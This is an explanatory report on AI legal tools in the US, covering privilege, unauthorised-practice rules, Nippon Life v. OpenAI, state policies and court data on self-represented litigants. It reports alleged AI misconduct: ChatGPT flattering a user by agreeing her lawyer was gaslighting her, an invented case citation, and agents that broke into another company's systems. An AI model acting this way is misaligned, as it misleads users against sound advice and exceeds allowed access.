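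Since *Padilla v. Kentucky* (2010), defence lawyers have had to advise non-citizen clients about the risk that a guilty plea will lead to deportation. Their files therefore contain countries of birth, dates of entry and sometimes an admission that a client is in the country illegally. Immigration officials can issue some subpoenas without a judge's approval, and it seems unsettled whether they could use one to obtain a lawyer's prompts. The safest course is to leave names, addresses and registration numbers out of the prompt, since a lawyer rarely needs them to ask whether a particular theft conviction leads to deportation.

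State laws generally restrict access to juvenile court records, and some require a judge's permission to share them. Uploading such a record to an outside company could break one of these laws even if the privilege survived, though this is a prediction about how courts would apply confidentiality laws to AI. An office should check its state's statute and keep these files out of outside tools until it has a clear answer. This precaution adds little work, because many juvenile files are short enough to read without AI.

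A client's informed consent can meet the lawyer's ethical duty, but it does not bind a prosecutor or make an insecure tool confidential. It is also harder to obtain fairly in public defence, where clients did not choose their lawyer and may fear that refusing will slow their case. The lawyer should name the tool, explain what data its provider keeps and for how long, and offer to do the work without the tool. If the client is a child, the lawyer owes this explanation to the child, not the parent, because the privilege belongs to the child.

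## Nippon Life v. OpenAI and Colorado's policy: when AI help counts as practising law

Judge Rakoff refused to treat Bradley Heppner's conversations with Claude as privileged, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. That also raises the question of whether software may give legal help at all. American states prohibit the unauthorised practice of law, mostly under rules much older than chatbots. A defender who uses an AI assistant to prepare a case already has a licence, so these rules matter most to legal aid offices, courts and companies that want to offer an assistant directly to the public.

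### Why states require a licence

In the early United States, many states let almost anyone practise law. New Hampshire opened the profession to every citizen over 21 in 1842, and Indiana's constitution of 1851 opened it to every voter, according to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026). Illinois was stricter. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), its supreme court rejected a brief that an unlicensed agent had signed for a litigant, saying that the licensing law protected litigants from the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Corporations later competed with lawyers for legal work, and in 1917 Illinois banned them from providing legal services.

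Rules against practising law without a licence can protect clients, lawyers' incomes or both. Unlicensed immigration advisers, often called notarios, have taken people's savings and filed hopeless applications that exposed them to deportation. But a draft report on legal technology in *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), from the Utah Supreme Court's Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform, cites research showing that lawyers report suspected violations more often than consumers do. Prosecutions are rare. The draft also points out that tax software applies the law to a user's own facts, which some states would define as practising law, yet nobody proposes to shut it down.

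Organisations can fear a rule even when regulators seldom enforce it. In Utah, unauthorised practice can be a misdemeanour, and anyone it harms can sue. The Utah committee found that this risk deters some legal services providers with little money from using AI tools that would help them do more.

### One tenant's question, answered twice

Most states distinguish legal information, which anyone may give, from legal advice, which generally requires a licence. New York's courts define legal practice as giving advice "directed to particular clients". In 1967 the state's highest court allowed the sale of a book on avoiding probate, with sample forms, because the author had written it for the general public. Utah's rule describes practising law as applying legal principles to another person's "facts and circumstances".

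Suppose a tenant in New York asks a chatbot what to do about a landlord who has kept an $1,800 deposit. The tenant moved out five weeks ago and has heard nothing since.

- *Information:* "A New York landlord generally has 14 days after a tenant leaves to return the deposit or send an itemised list of deductions. A landlord who misses the deadline loses the right to keep any of it. Some homes, such as rent-controlled apartments, are exempt. Tenants can sue in small claims court."
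- *Advice:* "Your landlord missed the deadline by three weeks and owes you the full $1,800. Send the letter I have drafted below, and sue in small claims court if he has not paid within ten days."

The second answer adds a subtraction, a conclusion and a plan. The tenant wanted these, since many people who read a general rule cannot tell whether it covers them. They also add risk, because if the apartment is rent-controlled, the second answer is wrong even though the first is still right.

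A chatbot can easily cross the line from legal information into advice. If the tenant replies, "So does he owe me the money?", any direct answer is advice, and a language model will usually give one unless the developer has restricted it. The National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025) argues that the distinction "simply no longer makes sense". The distinction is still useful to someone designing a cautious tool, but it is a poor test of whether an answer will hurt anyone, because both general information and specific advice can be right or wrong.

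In England and Wales, people can give legal advice without a lawyer's licence, which the law requires only for certain other activities. Advisers at Citizens Advice who are not lawyers can therefore pass on answers drafted by the charity's AI assistant, Caddy. A charity that did the same in an American state might be breaking the law.

### What Nippon says ChatGPT did

On 4 March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026), the American subsidiary of a Japanese insurer, sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago. Except for the court's rulings, the events described below are the company's allegations.

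Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer. In 2019, Nippon approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. It stopped paying in November 2021, and she sued. In January 2024, while represented by lawyers, she accepted a settlement payment and gave up all claims over the policy. The court dismissed her case with prejudice, meaning she could not bring it again.

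A year later she told one of her lawyers that she wanted to challenge the settlement. He replied that she had signed a release and the case was closed. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he was. She then fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, in which she argued, among other things, that her lawyers had pressed her to sign a blank signature page. In February 2025 the judge denied the motion, finding that her "second thoughts" were not a valid reason to reopen the lawsuit.

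Nippon counts 21 further motions in that case. Dela Torre also added the company to a second lawsuit, in which it counts 44 motions and similar requests, plus 14 requests that the court accept facts without proof. One filing cited a 2013 federal decision called *Carr v. Gateway*, which does not exist. (The Illinois Supreme Court did decide a *Carr v. Gateway* about an arbitration clause in 2011, so ChatGPT may have garbled a real case.)

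Nippon claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract, helped Dela Torre abuse the court process, and violated the Illinois Attorney Act by practising law without a licence. The first claim requires proof that OpenAI knew about the contract and intentionally induced her to break it. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to the trade site Legal.io's *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

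The Attorney Act, which dates from the 1800s, bars unlicensed people from practising law. Kalish thinks the 1917 law that bars corporations from practising law would fit a company like OpenAI much better, but Nippon did not plead it. This leaves room to argue about whether software can break a rule that legislators wrote for people.

### OpenAI's defence, and a case without a ruling

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reported that the company told the court ChatGPT is not a person and has no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that users agree not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. It also argued that a language model predicts likely words, so it cannot have the knowledge or intent that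 the interference claim requires.

Nippon answered that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its product. It argued that OpenAI showed intent in how it trained the model and knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. Nippon also quoted a report in which OpenAI described AI agents that had broken into another company's systems as "hyperfocused" on a goal. OpenAI replied that persistence does not show that a system desires an outcome.

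OpenAI can consistently praise ChatGPT as a tool that improves access to justice and call it a mere word predictor, though Kalish accuses the company of inconsistency. A book of legal forms also helps people get justice, and it has no understanding of the law. The weakness in OpenAI's position is that ChatGPT, unlike a book, can give advice about a particular person's case, which the law treats differently from general information. It allegedly analysed a letter about Dela Torre's case and assessed her lawyer. Kalish writes that if a friend without a licence had given her the same help, the violation would be obvious.

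The interference claim looks weaker. By Nippon's own account, Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement four days before she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT. Nippon also relies partly on the tone and layout of her filings to infer that ChatGPT wrote them, including a scales-of-justice symbol that also appears in ChatGPT's answers. These features may show that ChatGPT wrote the motions, but not that it gave her the idea of filing them.

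*Designed to Cross*, a commentary published by Stanford Law School, argues that the underlying failure was the chatbot's design, not its hallucination. On the facts alleged, this is right. The invented case wasted some of Nippon's time, but the greater harm came earlier, when the chatbot sided with a user against a lawyer whose advice was correct, which a citation checker would not have caught.

The case was still pending when Kalish wrote about it on 9 October 2026, and the judge does not appear to have ruled on OpenAI's motion since. Legal aid offices have a stake in the result. Landlords and debt collectors settle many cases with people who have no lawyer, some of whom have good grounds to undo the settlement. If Nippon wins on its broadest theory, a landlord might sue the maker of a tenants' chatbot for helping a tenant challenge a bad settlement.

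### What Colorado promises, and to whom

Colorado has tried to reduce this kind of fear without changing its law. In September 2025 its Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, which investigates unauthorised practice for the state's supreme court, adopted a policy of not prosecuting some providers of legal-help technology. A working group had considered adding an exemption to the rules, but found it hard to write one that left room for innovation and still protected consumers.

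The Utah committee lists the policy's main conditions:

- a lawyer supervises the tool or oversees its quality;
- the provider clearly discloses that it is not a licensed lawyer;
- the provider explains how it handles private information;
- users acknowledge what the service is and what its limits are;
- there is no evidence of misconduct, such as deceptive claims or harm to consumers.

According to minutes of a May 2026 meeting in Utah, where Colorado's regulator Jessica Yates spoke, the provider must also take reasonable steps to reduce errors and must not act as the user's representative. The policy is a three-year pilot, so it should expire in September 2028. It excludes matters that involve incarceration, juvenile detention, safety or custody decisions, and therefore nearly everything a public defender does.

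Yates told the ABA Journal that the policy is meant for people representing themselves, such as tenants in disputes with landlords (Berman, *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*). A charity offering a deposit-letter tool would have a good chance of meeting the conditions if a housing lawyer reviewed the tool's answers and the charity told users plainly what the tool is. ChatGPT probably would not, unless a lawyer oversaw its legal answers.

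The policy gives even the charity little protection. Bednarz, Byram and colleagues (2026), in *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, say that such a policy is not a safe harbour, although the Utah draft calls it one. It does not change the law, a provider cannot use it as a defence in a civil suit, and it does not bind other enforcement bodies or the regulator's successors. A September guide from the Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, *Understanding Practice of Law Issue* (2026), still warns that providers "could be engaged in the unauthorized practice of law". An opponent like Nippon could therefore bring much the same suit against the provider of a tool that met every condition.

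### The toolkit, Texas and Utah

Bednarz and colleagues work at IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, and the Duke Center on Law & Tech. They want other states to adapt Colorado's approach because a regulator can adopt such a policy quickly and revise it as the technology changes. They call the approach "a bridge, not a destination" and admit that fifty different policies could make an already inconsistent system more confusing.

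Their toolkit treats general chatbots as riskier than tools built for legal problems, which usually have a narrower scope and a way to reach a person. This is a sensible starting point, but tools built for law can still be inaccurate. The commercial legal research products in the tests that Cheong and colleagues cite made frequent errors.

The National Center for State Courts offers states three options, which they can combine. States can permit vetted AI tools that meet rules on disclosure, data security and transparency. They can set up a sandbox, in which a regulator lets companies test services that would otherwise be illegal. Or they can limit the offence of unauthorised practice of law to people who falsely present themselves as lawyers, which would free companies to give legal help outside court.

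Utah already has a sandbox, but its results are discouraging. The programme opened in August 2020, before the public had access to any significant generative model, and had two full-time staff for most of its work. The one service it authorised with little or no lawyer involvement never launched. Three others used software with some lawyer involvement, including one that helped people clear criminal records. There were few complaints, but the committee warns that little can be learned from so little data. Meanwhile, millions of people began using chatbots, and no company asked Utah for permission.

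The committee's draft of August 2026 therefore recommends an exemption for technology that displays clear notices. These would tell users that:

1. the tool is not a lawyer;
2. what they type is not privileged or confidential and could be used in litigation;
3. the tool can make mistakes and does not replace a licensed lawyer.

The second notice would usefully warn someone facing criminal charges. But it is too broad, since *Warner v. Gilbarco* protected the AI material of a woman suing without a lawyer. It might also weaken a user's position, because a judge who reasons like Rakoff could treat the notice as proof that the user expected no privacy.

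| Approach | Status | Main condition for the tool | Must a lawyer be involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Policy in force, three-year pilot | Oversight, disclosures and no evidence of harm | Yes, as supervisor or in quality checks |
| Texas | Statute in force | A clear statement that the product does not replace a lawyer | No |
| Utah | Draft rule | Three notices | Undecided |
| National Center for State Courts, narrowest definition | Proposal | The provider does not pose as a lawyer | No |

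The Texas legislature passed its statute in 1999, after a federal judge had banned the sale of a program called Quicken Family Lawyer, though the Utah draft describes the statute as recent. Texas has now had a disclaimer rule for more than 25 years. This is the closest thing to a test of what Utah is considering, but nobody seems to have measured whether the rule left Texans better or worse off.

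Disclaimers are easy to add, and companies already use them, but they are weak protection against a wrong answer. The caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment dealt with benefits for a living and still could not tell how accurate their chatbot was. A tenant who reads "this tool can make mistakes" still doesn't know whether the deadline on the screen is wrong. Requiring a lawyer's oversight, as Colorado does, gives more protection because someone has to look at the answers.

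New York may take the opposite approach. A bill there would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to Legal.io, but the Utah draft describes it as a ban on legal advice from chatbots. The difference matters for legal aid. Sateesh Nori, who works on legal services in New York, told the Utah group that the legislation could shut down two of his organisation's tools, Roxanne, which helps tenants with poor housing conditions, and Depositron, which helps them recover deposits. A law that prohibited only impersonation would pose little danger to either tool.

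The people making the case for reform overlap, so agreement between their documents is not independent confirmation. Jessica Bednarz of IAALS sat on the Colorado subcommittee that developed the policy, advised the Utah group and co-wrote the toolkit. The toolkit did have more than 250 contributors, including initially sceptical lawyers. None of the documents measures what happened to people who used the tools.

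### Upsolve and the free-speech defence

A nonprofit that cannot change the rules may argue that the rules violate its freedom of speech. *Upsolve v. James* is testing that argument in New York, but the case involves human advisers, not software.

Upsolve, which gives free help with debt, wanted to train people who are not lawyers, including the pastor John Udo-Okon, to advise New Yorkers sued by debt collectors. The state publishes a one-page form where defendants tick the defences that apply, such as "It is not my debt". The advisers would use a 12-page guide that lists questions to ask about each defence and explains when to tick the box. They would take no payment, follow lawyers' rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and refer people with harder cases elsewhere. Upsolve alleged that collectors win 70 to 90% of these lawsuits in New York by default, usually because the defendant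 never responds.

New York's rules allowed Upsolve to publish a general guide but barred Udo-Okon from using it to tell a neighbour which boxes to tick.

A federal judge blocked the state from enforcing its rules against the programme in 2022, but the Second Circuit set that order aside in September 2025. It agreed that the rules restrict speech when the state applies them to legal advice, but held that they do so regardless of the message. Such rules have to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which means they must serve an important public interest and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

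In March 2026, Judge Kaplan dismissed Upsolve's free speech lawsuit against New York before either side had gathered evidence for a trial (Kaplan, *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order*, 2026). He held that the state has a substantial interest in protecting people from incompetent or unethical representation and that its rules are narrow enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group’s Free Speech Lawsuit* (2026). Under the precedents he applied, the state could justify its rule by pointing to the overall problem, without showing that Upsolve's advisers would harm anyone.

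Upsolve has appealed. The Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief* says that the Supreme Court earlier declined to hear the case and that the main question now is whether New York must produce evidence of harm. In June, Berry and Greenberg (2026) filed another supporting brief in *Upsolve v. James* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The Second Circuit does not appear to have decided the appeal.

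For now, a legal aid group in New York would be unwise to rely on free speech to defend a chatbot. Upsolve's programme used trained people, a fixed script and outside experts who approved it, and it still lost. A chatbot's operator might also first have to persuade a court that machine-generated answers are its own speech.

### Two assistants for the public

Alaska's court system limited its Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) to probate, the process of settling a dead person's affairs. Its designers meant it to answer only from the court's own probate material. The court wanted AVA to give the same help as its self-help centre staff, who explain forms and procedures but do not act as lawyers.

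NBC News reported in January 2026 that AVA, planned as a three-month project, had taken more than a year. During testing, it suggested that people looking for legal help try the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. AVA made this error even though it was a narrow tool with a fixed set of documents and its developers were trying hard to stop it from making things up. Test users had already heard enough condolences and disliked getting more from AVA, so the team removed them.

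The team wrote 91 test questions but cut the list to 16 because checking so many answers took too long. That decision is understandable for a small court system, but 16 questions are too few to prove much. An assistant that gets one answer in six wrong would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 16 (5/6 to the sixteenth power). With 91 questions, the chance would be close to zero. AVA cost only about 11 cents for 20 queries, so the expense is the hours people spend checking it.

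Legal Aid of North Carolina has a broader assistant on its website, LIA, which gives information about civil legal problems. LawDroid, a legal technology company, worked on both LIA and AVA. Unlike a court's self-help centre, Legal Aid of North Carolina has lawyers who can take over from the software. But it does not seem to have published an error rate for LIA, and neither organisation seems to have published a rule for when a person must step in.

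The National Center for State Courts, which worked on AVA with Alaska, says a "disappointing number" of legal AI tools have launched with little evidence of testing. Untested tools can harm people who never use them. In March 2024 the news site The Markup found that New York City's chatbot for businesses was telling landlords they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is illegal there.

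An office with an AI assistant for the public could base its first rules for referring questions to a person on the exclusions in Colorado's policy. Questions about an arrest, domestic violence or child custody should go to a person, as should any question involving a court date or deadline within a few days. The assistant should give the phone number before the explanation, because a frightened reader may not reach the end. If nobody will answer that phone until Monday, the office should say so and give the number of someone who can answer sooner.

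### Compared with what?

Supporters of these tools argue that most users would not otherwise have a lawyer. In a statement that IAALS published with the toolkit, Sonja Ebron said the usual alternative to a well-designed legal tool "is no help at all." Her company, Courtroom5, sells such a tool, but the shortage of legal help is real. Bednarz and colleagues calculate that American lawyers would each have to increase their free work from about 30 hours a year to more than 900 to give some help to every household with a legal problem.

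How much protection a user needs depends on what would happen without the tool. A New Yorker who ignores a debt collector's lawsuit will probably lose the whole case. Bad help with the answer form can still do damage, for instance if the person doesn't tick the box for improper delivery of the court papers and so gives up that defence. But it can't make things much worse for someone who was about to lose by default, and a tool that is often right could save them a lot of money.

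Unlike the debtor, Dela Torre had a lawyer, a settlement payment and a correct answer, which, according to Nippon, the chatbot persuaded her not to trust. A tool that would help the debtor could harm her, even if it were equally accurate for both. A rule based on whether an answer is information or advice does not account for this difference. A well-designed assistant could at least ask whether the user has a lawyer, has signed a settlement or has a court date.

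People who cannot reach legal aid can ask ChatGPT, and many do, so the alternative is also no longer "no help at all". Unauthorised-practice rules have done little to stop this, but they make legal aid offices hesitate to publish narrower tools that their own lawyers have checked. Jeff Ward, who directs the Duke centre, says in the IAALS statement that the rules make building such technology hardest for people with professional duties and "easiest for those carrying none".

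Colorado's conditions are the better model for civil problems, because they reward a provider for having a lawyer check the work. Their main gap is that they don't protect providers from private lawsuits. A state could pass a statute protecting free tools that meet the conditions, while still letting users sue over bad advice. It should also require providers to publish their test results and errors, since Utah's sandbox has collected too little data to show whether its services have harmed anyone.

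## Federal courts since 2022: do people without lawyers fare better with AI?

Some people who ask ChatGPT for legal help go on to sue. The largest body of evidence on how they fare comes from the US federal courts, which keep data on every civil case. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) studies more than 4.5 million of these cases, excluding those brought by prisoners.

For nearly two decades, people without lawyers appeared in about 11% of the cases. The share began to climb in fiscal 2024, which started in October 2023.

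| Fiscal year | Cases with a self-represented party | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022, average | 23,210 | About 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

A second federal database gives higher shares, 14.1% in 2022 and 19.9% in 2025, but a similar rise.

Almost all of the growth came from people who started lawsuits. The number of self-represented plaintiffs roughly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while the number of self-represented defendants fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Lawyers filed about as many cases as before or slightly more, so they did not lose business overall.

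### Which lawsuits people bring alone

Shah and Levy sorted 86 types of case by how often people had represented themselves before 2022. The rise occurred mainly in the types where self-representation was already common, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination. There was little rise in patent, insurance and product liability cases.

They explain this with a simple model. A person hires a lawyer if having one is worth more to them than it costs. Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and is worth $5,500 to someone with a discrimination claim. If a chatbot can do $1,000 worth of the drafting, the lawyer is now worth only $4,500, and the person files alone. In general, if the lawyer's price is *p* and the chatbot's help is worth *a*, then

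rise in the self-represented share ≈ *a* × *f*(*p*),

where *f*(*p*) measures how many people were close to the tipping point. Many civil rights plaintiffs were, but hardly anyone with a patent claim was. Other people would never have sued at all without AI, and the court data cannot separate them from those who would have hired a lawyer.

The most direct evidence of AI use comes from Vermont, where self-represented filings rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the increase came from immigrants who had waited a long time for a decision on a green card or similar application and wanted a judge to order one. They shared instructions online. One applicant wrote on Reddit that Microsoft's Copilot had produced a first draft, which a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr improved for $150. Shah and Levy consider these claims legitimate. Vermont is too small to explain the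 national rise, since leaving it out lowers the 2024 share by less than half a percentage point.

### Did AI cause the rise?

Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI caused any change. ChatGPT became available everywhere at once, so they have no courts without AI to study and can only compare recent years with earlier ones. Other things also changed in those years.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes two other causes for the rise in self-represented filings. American household debt had grown to $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind get sued and cannot afford lawyers. Federal agencies that used to sue on the public's behalf also pulled back in 2025, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*,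 Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says self-represented filings also rose around the Great Recession, long before chatbots.

Debt is a weak explanation for this rise, because it should produce more defendants without lawyers, and their number fell. The retreat of the agencies fits the 2025 jump better, but the share had already risen by three points in fiscal 2024, which ended before the change of administration. Georgetown Law also points out that the upward trend started in 2021, but by 2022 the share had only returned to its 2019 level. AI is therefore the most likely main cause, though nobody knows how many of the extra lawsuits it caused.

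To look for AI-written text, Shah and Levy took a random sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, with 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026, and ran them through a commercial AI detector from Pangram Labs. They used the 800 complaints from before 2023 to check for false positives, since almost nobody could have written those with a chatbot, and the detector flagged one. It flagged 1% of complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026.

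False alarms at the earlier rate cannot explain that increase. But 18% of 200 is only 36 complaints, so the true share could be anywhere between 13% and 24%. The sample also mixes complaints by lawyers with complaints by people without them. Lawyers are probably overrepresented, because they upload many of the documents in the archive that Shah and Levy used. The sample shows that AI text has reached the federal courts, but it doesn't establish what share of self-represented plaintiffs use AI, which may well be higher than 18%.

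Georgetown Law mistakenly treats all 1,600 complaints as filed by people without lawyers, but its concern about who might be wrongly flagged is sound. Some detectors often mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text. If lawyers wrote most of the 800 older complaints, the check is weak evidence of how often immigrants who write their own would be wrongly flagged.

### More paper in every case

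Court staff record each filing, order and hearing as an entry on the case's docket. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than the average before AI. The average increase since late 2022 was lower, at 64%, because most of the growth came in 2025.

The 158% increase reflects both more cases and more entries per case. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of cases per court must have risen by about 87% (2.58 ÷ 1.38 = 1.87). Entries per case also rose by 23% when both sides had lawyers, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. The figures come from 54 of the 94 federal trial courts. They are a rough measure of judges' work because a one-line scheduling order counts the same as a 200-page motion.

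The increase also affects opponents. Kristin White, who defends employers, estimated in Strom (2026), *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, that a case against a self-represented worker costs 10% to 15% more than a typical one. Another defence lawyer said she was receiving replies to her filings within an hour. Both lawyers have an interest in describing such cases as a nuisance, and a worker who answers a motion promptly is also following the rules.

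Some judges see an improvement. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, said people without lawyers were writing better complaints and more informed replies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). But one reply that had seemed sensible to her cited cases that did not exist.

So far the extra work has not visibly slowed the courts. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases filed from 2023 to 2025 ended within 180 days about as often as those filed before the pandemic.

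### Outcomes, and the problem of unfinished cases

Recent cases are hard to judge because many are still open. Suppose half of all lawsuits end in dismissal after four months and half in settlement after 20 months. Among lawsuits filed six months ago, the only finished ones would be dismissals. A researcher who looked only at finished cases would conclude that plaintiffs had started losing every case.

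Shah and Levy avoid this error by giving every case the same amount of time. They keep only cases filed at least 180 days before their data end, and count only what happened within 180 days of filing:

share finished = cases that ended within 180 days ÷ all cases filed at least 180 days before the data end.

Among the finished cases in the study, judges dismissed 60% before AI and 63% after. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and clear losses for the self-represented side fell from 19% to 13%. Clear wins stayed below 1%.

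The fall in losses may have little to do with AI. The figures appear to combine plaintiffs and defendants, and defendants now make up a much smaller share of the group. If defendants without lawyers lose by judgment more often than plaintiffs do, that shift alone would lower the loss rate.

However, the correction leaves out the outcomes of most cases in which the plaintiff survives a motion to dismiss and goes on to exchange evidence, because those cases rarely finish within 180 days. If AI helps people get that far, these figures would exclude most of the benefit.

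The odds have not changed, but more people are getting settlements. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, though the data do not show what they were worth. Dismissals also roughly doubled, from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Self-represented plaintiffs had poor odds to begin with, losing 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to an earlier study reported in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

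### Do AI-written complaints do worse?

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) used much of the same court data and found a similar rise, from 11.3% of plaintiffs to 16.9%. Before ChatGPT's release, the share grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Afterward it grew by about three points a year, the kind of gradual growth usually seen as a technology spreads.

Cohen-Sasson, who directs the Miami Law & AI Lab, then examined 12,842 complaints that people had filed without lawyers in civil rights cases and cases under various other federal statutes. The study scored each complaint on three features of AI prose instead of using a commercial detector: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. It flagged a complaint if its average rank on the three was above roughly the 75th percentile. Some complaints from before ChatGPT were also flagged,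 so the increase in the flagged share is more useful than the share itself. Among complaints that people wrote freely instead of on a court form, the share rose by 13.9 percentage points.

The flagged complaints contained more legal citations but did worse in court.

| Freely written complaints since ChatGPT | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
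| Dismissed, among finished cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in wins is too uncertain to support a conclusion, because 6.4% is three wins out of 47. The difference in dismissals is statistically stronger, but unfinished cases could explain some of it. Cohen-Sasson compares finished cases without giving each the same time to finish. Flagged complaints became more common every year, so they are on average more recent than the others, and the recent cases that have finished are mostly quick dismissals. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many cases are still pending, but we would need a comparison within equal time windows, like Shah and Levy's, to see how much of the gap remains.

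Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons why the gap might be real. A federal complaint has to set out facts that make the claim plausible, and a chatbot is better at supplying citations than at finding the facts that matter. Drafting used to be hard enough to discourage people with weak claims. A lawyer might also have talked them out of suing, but a chatbot tends to agree with its user, as Nippon Life says happened with Graciela Dela Torre.

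A longer document can hurt a litigant's case. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer in Ohio, told Law360 Pulse that a woman suing one of his firm's clients had filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, which he thinks she wrote with AI. The court struck most of them and then threw out the case. Tyminski believes that with a lawyer "she would have recovered something."

### How selection can hide a benefit or a harm

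Neither study can show whether AI helps a given person, because AI also changes who sues. Suppose that before AI, 100 people a year sue without a lawyer and 20 of them settle. After AI arrives, another 50 sue.

| | The original 100 | The 50 newcomers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 succeed | Do not sue | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| AI helps, but newcomers have weak claims | 25 succeed | 5 succeed | 30 of 150 (20%) |
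| AI does harm, but newcomers have strong claims | 15 succeed | 15 succeed | 30 of 150 (20%) |

The success rate is 20% in every row, so a stable rate like the one Shah and Levy found is compatible with AI making people better off, worse off or neither. If people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer have good claims, they raise the success rate of the self-represented group, even though some of them would have done better with a lawyer.

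Selection also affects Cohen-Sasson's comparison. About 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others. Someone new to the courts may be more likely to paste in a chatbot's text unchanged and to sue in the wrong place. A careful user who rewrites the draft, or uses AI only to look up the rules, probably ends up in the unflagged group. The study may therefore compare careless AI users with a mix of careful users and people who didn't use AI.

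### The people these studies leave out

State and local courts hear more than 90% of American civil cases, including nearly all evictions and most debt collection. Shah and Levy expect AI to have a larger effect there than in federal courts, because the rules are simpler and the fees lower. Some early evidence from California supports this. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties.

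But the typical legal aid client is a defendant. A study of people who chose to sue in federal court is weak evidence about a tenant who has five or ten days to respond to a landlord. In Los Angeles eviction cases in 2023, nearly 92% of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14% of tenants, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026). More than half of the tenants never filed an answer, and about a third of the cases ended in a default judgment.

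Both studies also exclude petitions from prisoners, who often have no internet access. Neither covers criminal cases, so they aren't evidence that a person charged with a crime could manage with a chatbot instead of a public defender.

### What happens when laypeople get help

An experiment could avoid the selection problem by giving AI help to some people at random and following their cases. None of the available experiments has done this for people in court, but several have tested parts of the process.

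*Asking the question.* In a small Chinese experiment, *LexPilot* (2026), 16 students read about real civil cases and then described them from memory to a legal assistant. The law students included 86.6% of the key facts, while the other students included 68.1% in descriptions that were almost as long. In a larger Czech experiment, *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025), 1,252 people sent 3,847 legal questions to GPT-4, and about 70% of the questions contained no facts about the person's own case. Even a perfect model would give the wrong advice if a tenant did not mention that the landlord had accepted last month's rent.

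*Judging the answer.* In an experiment its researchers described in Stuff, a South African technology magazine, people were more willing to act on legal advice from ChatGPT than from a lawyer when they did not know the source, and equally willing when they did. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment on general questions, not law. Seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy from 63% to 69%, but it raised their confidence from 67% to 78%, so they became more overconfident.

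The closest evidence on whether AI helps people without lawyers win their cases comes from an Arizona study of online help without AI. Researchers gave tenants a link to a website where they could look up their case, find defences and fill in court forms automatically. The link did not improve attendance or outcomes overall, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants*. Hispanic tenants who got it became more likely to receive an eviction order. A chatbot might do better because it can answer follow-up questions, but the Arizona result is a good reason not to assume so.

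Better evidence may come from Los Angeles, where Stanford researchers are running a randomised trial of clearer eviction notices, text reminders and free online access to court documents. Bernal and Caspi (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, registered what appears to be the same trial, which will measure how many tenants file an answer, get a lawyer, lose by default or receive an eviction order. The Stanford team also plans to test an AI tool that directs people to legal help. It has not published results for either study.

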